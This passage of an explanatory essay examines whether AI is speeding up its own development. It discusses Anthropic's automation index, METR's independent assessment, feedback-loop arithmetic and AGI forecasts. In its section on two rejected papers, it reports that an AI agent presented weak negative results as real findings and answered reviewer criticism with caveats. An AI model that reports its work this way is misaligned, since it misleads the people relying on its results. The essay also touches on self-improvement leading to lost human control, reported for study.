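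Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, also explain how progress could speed up and then stall. AI might greatly improve one part of the training process and leave another unchanged. If the two parts use equal amounts of computing power, a 100-fold reduction in the first cuts the total only by about half. Some parts also have a ceiling. For example, software that already gets 50 percent of the possible performance out of a chip can only become twice as good. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations "growth spurts", and a company in the middle of one could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

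### What Anthropic reports

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how much research AI does inside a company. In September 2026, in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, which Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, describes:

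- At AL0, AI plays no part in the work.
- At AL3, AI "collaborates", which means that it does large chunks of the work under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI works with no human in the loop.

Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. To reach AL5, a system would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

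Anthropic reported all of these figures itself, deriving them from internal records such as Slack messages and using its own models to make the ratings. The index also measures a share of the work, which can differ a lot from a share of the progress. If people kept the slow tasks, Claude could lead most of the work without making the company much faster.

Anthropic's tests of research skill have a similar limitation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from reproducing published results about 20 percent of the time in 2024 to nearly always succeeding fifteen months later, on a benchmark that supplies the original code and data. On an internal test of speeding up training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it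 four times faster. Both tasks have a definite right answer or a score, so we would expect a savant to do them well.

One of Anthropic's tests did concern judgement. It compared the next step a researcher had taken with the step a model proposed, and the model's was better 64 percent of the time. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* points out that the company used only 129 moments, which it had picked because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. That selection made it easier for the model to do better, so the result doesn't show how the two would compare on typical decisions.

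*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI automates. One measure it proposes is the split of research spending between capital and labour. This measure would be hard to inflate, since few companies keep paying people whose work a machine does just as well.

### An outside check

In November 2026, METR published the first detailed assessment of this kind by an outside group. It had spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence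 interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of it to the use of AI, but warned that this number was very uncertain.

METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's own because it included models that Anthropic had not released. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Opus 5.5 in September, and later about 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. Epoch's public index may have risen so steadily since 2024 because outsiders can't add unreleased models to it.

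Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He acknowledged that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR takes no payment for such assessments, but AI companies give it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

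METR also gave reasons the estimate might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look faster than it was. The first reason matters most here, because a company could become twice as fast at improving mathematics and programming while its models' other gaps closed no faster than before.

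People were still in charge of the research. Anthropic's researchers used AI mostly as an assistant, and according to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, but they don't contradict its main result. If half of the company's research became 12 times faster and the other half stayed the same, the research overall would be about 1.8 times faster.

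METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months. But it said it had no confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the part of research that METR's index leaves out. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made them public, so an agent couldn't look up the answers. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 worth of model use, computing power for experiments and access to the web. Each team, which had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference.

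The agent did all the engineering without help, but both teams rejected its work, giving it overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had understood the questions and proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken. But it tested its ideas on small datasets, some of them made up for the purpose, and presented weak negative results as real findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours of each project and finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

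As instructed, the agent sent its drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. They raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agent needed to redesign the study, but it mostly added caveats to what it had already written. It had the criticism, time and money but lacked the judgement to use them, so more programming skill would not have helped much.

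Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, and nearly all of the failures recurred. Still, two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Newer models have since replaced both of the models tested, and nobody has published the same test on the newer ones.

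Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. In 2025 a major language conference accepted a paper by an AI system called Zochi, though people helped prepare the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues give two reasons to discount such successes. A developer can submit many papers and mention only the ones that get in. Reviewing is also erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

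AI agents have already beaten human experts at narrower research tasks, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. Unlike in broader research, a computer can score each attempt at these tasks. Current systems therefore look much like savants within AI research, strong at engineering and optimisation but weak at deciding what is worth doing.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

AI can start a feedback loop without doing research alone. If better models make human researchers more productive, those researchers will build the next models sooner. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this effect would have to be for progress to keep accelerating with no further growth in staff or computing power.

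Their calculation starts from the fact that ideas get harder to find. By their estimates, the efficiency of AI training methods has roughly tripled each year, but so has the research effort that went into improving them. Researchers have thus had to double their effort for each doubling in efficiency, just to keep up a steady pace. For the loop to sustain itself, AI has to supply that extra effort:

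1. Doubling the efficiency of training methods adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
2. A model that is 4.5 points better must then at least double the effective research effort.
3. That works out at about 15 percent more research productivity per point.

They compare this threshold with a rough estimate of the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers no clear advantage. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

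The loop was therefore too weak to sustain itself over that period, even using a figure that Cunningham and colleagues think is probably too high. For the same reason, Good went too far in saying that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. They could design better machines without causing one if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

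But the authors believe that the return per point is rising, and polls at Anthropic support this. In October, staff reported a 12-fold productivity gain, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Five points at 15 percent each would also double productivity, so if the newer model was less than about five points better, the staff's estimates would put the return above the 15 percent threshold. The polls are too informal to establish that, and people's productivity at their own tasks usually rises by more than the output of the whole research effort, but the results suggest that the 9 percent figure is out of date.

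A self-sustaining loop of AI improvement still might not make a savant versatile. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which help with the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. Each model could use its skill at optimising code to make the next model better at it, with little gain in fields where data is scarce or success is hard to check. They think this lopsided acceleration is more likely in the near future than a broad one. It might bring rapid advances in mathematics, software and computational chemistry but slow progress in messier work.

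They also describe how the narrow kind could turn into the broad kind. A system working only to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while in use. Sutskever and Patel both see slow learning as the main difference between models and people. One such discovery could fill many gaps at once. The savant argument is most plausible here, but it depends on a breakthrough that nobody has reported.

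### What the forecasts ask for

Predictions about when AI will reach or surpass human ability differ by decades, partly because they concern different ranges of abilities. The narrowest cover only AI research. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts an "automated coder", which could replace all the programmers at an AI company. A system could meet that definition and still have the poor research judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 would require a wider range of abilities. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

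The forecasts of more general systems are:

| Forecast | What the AI must be able to do | Median date | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | As one system, pass a text-only Turing test, do well on a common-sense language test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game quickly | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus, "first general" AI | As one system, pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, answer expert questions in many fields, write programs, and assemble a model car | October 2032 | July 2026 |
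| AI Impacts, "high-level machine intelligence" | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help | 2047 | Late 2023 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | April–May 2026 |

Some of these dates are conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which its experts thought 80 percent likely. Someone who agreed, and who gave AGI even odds of arriving by 2050 if it arrives before 2100, would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40 percent. Their even-odds date would therefore be later than 2050. AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science.

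The people making the forecasts also differ. Anyone can join the forecasting website Metaculus, and those who answer its questions about AGI may be unusually interested in the subject. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, before the models discussed here existed. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a chosen panel of experts, along with "superforecasters", who have good records on other questions. The institute's definition leaves out physical work, which AI Impacts includes, yet its experts gave a later date, so the breadth of the definitions can't explain the whole pattern.

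Comparisons within one source are safer. On Metaculus, where the two groups of forecasters probably largely overlap, the more demanding system is expected about four years after the weaker one. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2116, 69 years later than for every task, although the two dates should be close because occupations are made up of tasks. People's answers evidently depend at least as much on a question's wording as on the abilities it describes.

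None of these dates marks when an AI system becomes dangerous. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus thought even "weakly general" AI was two years away. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for hacking.
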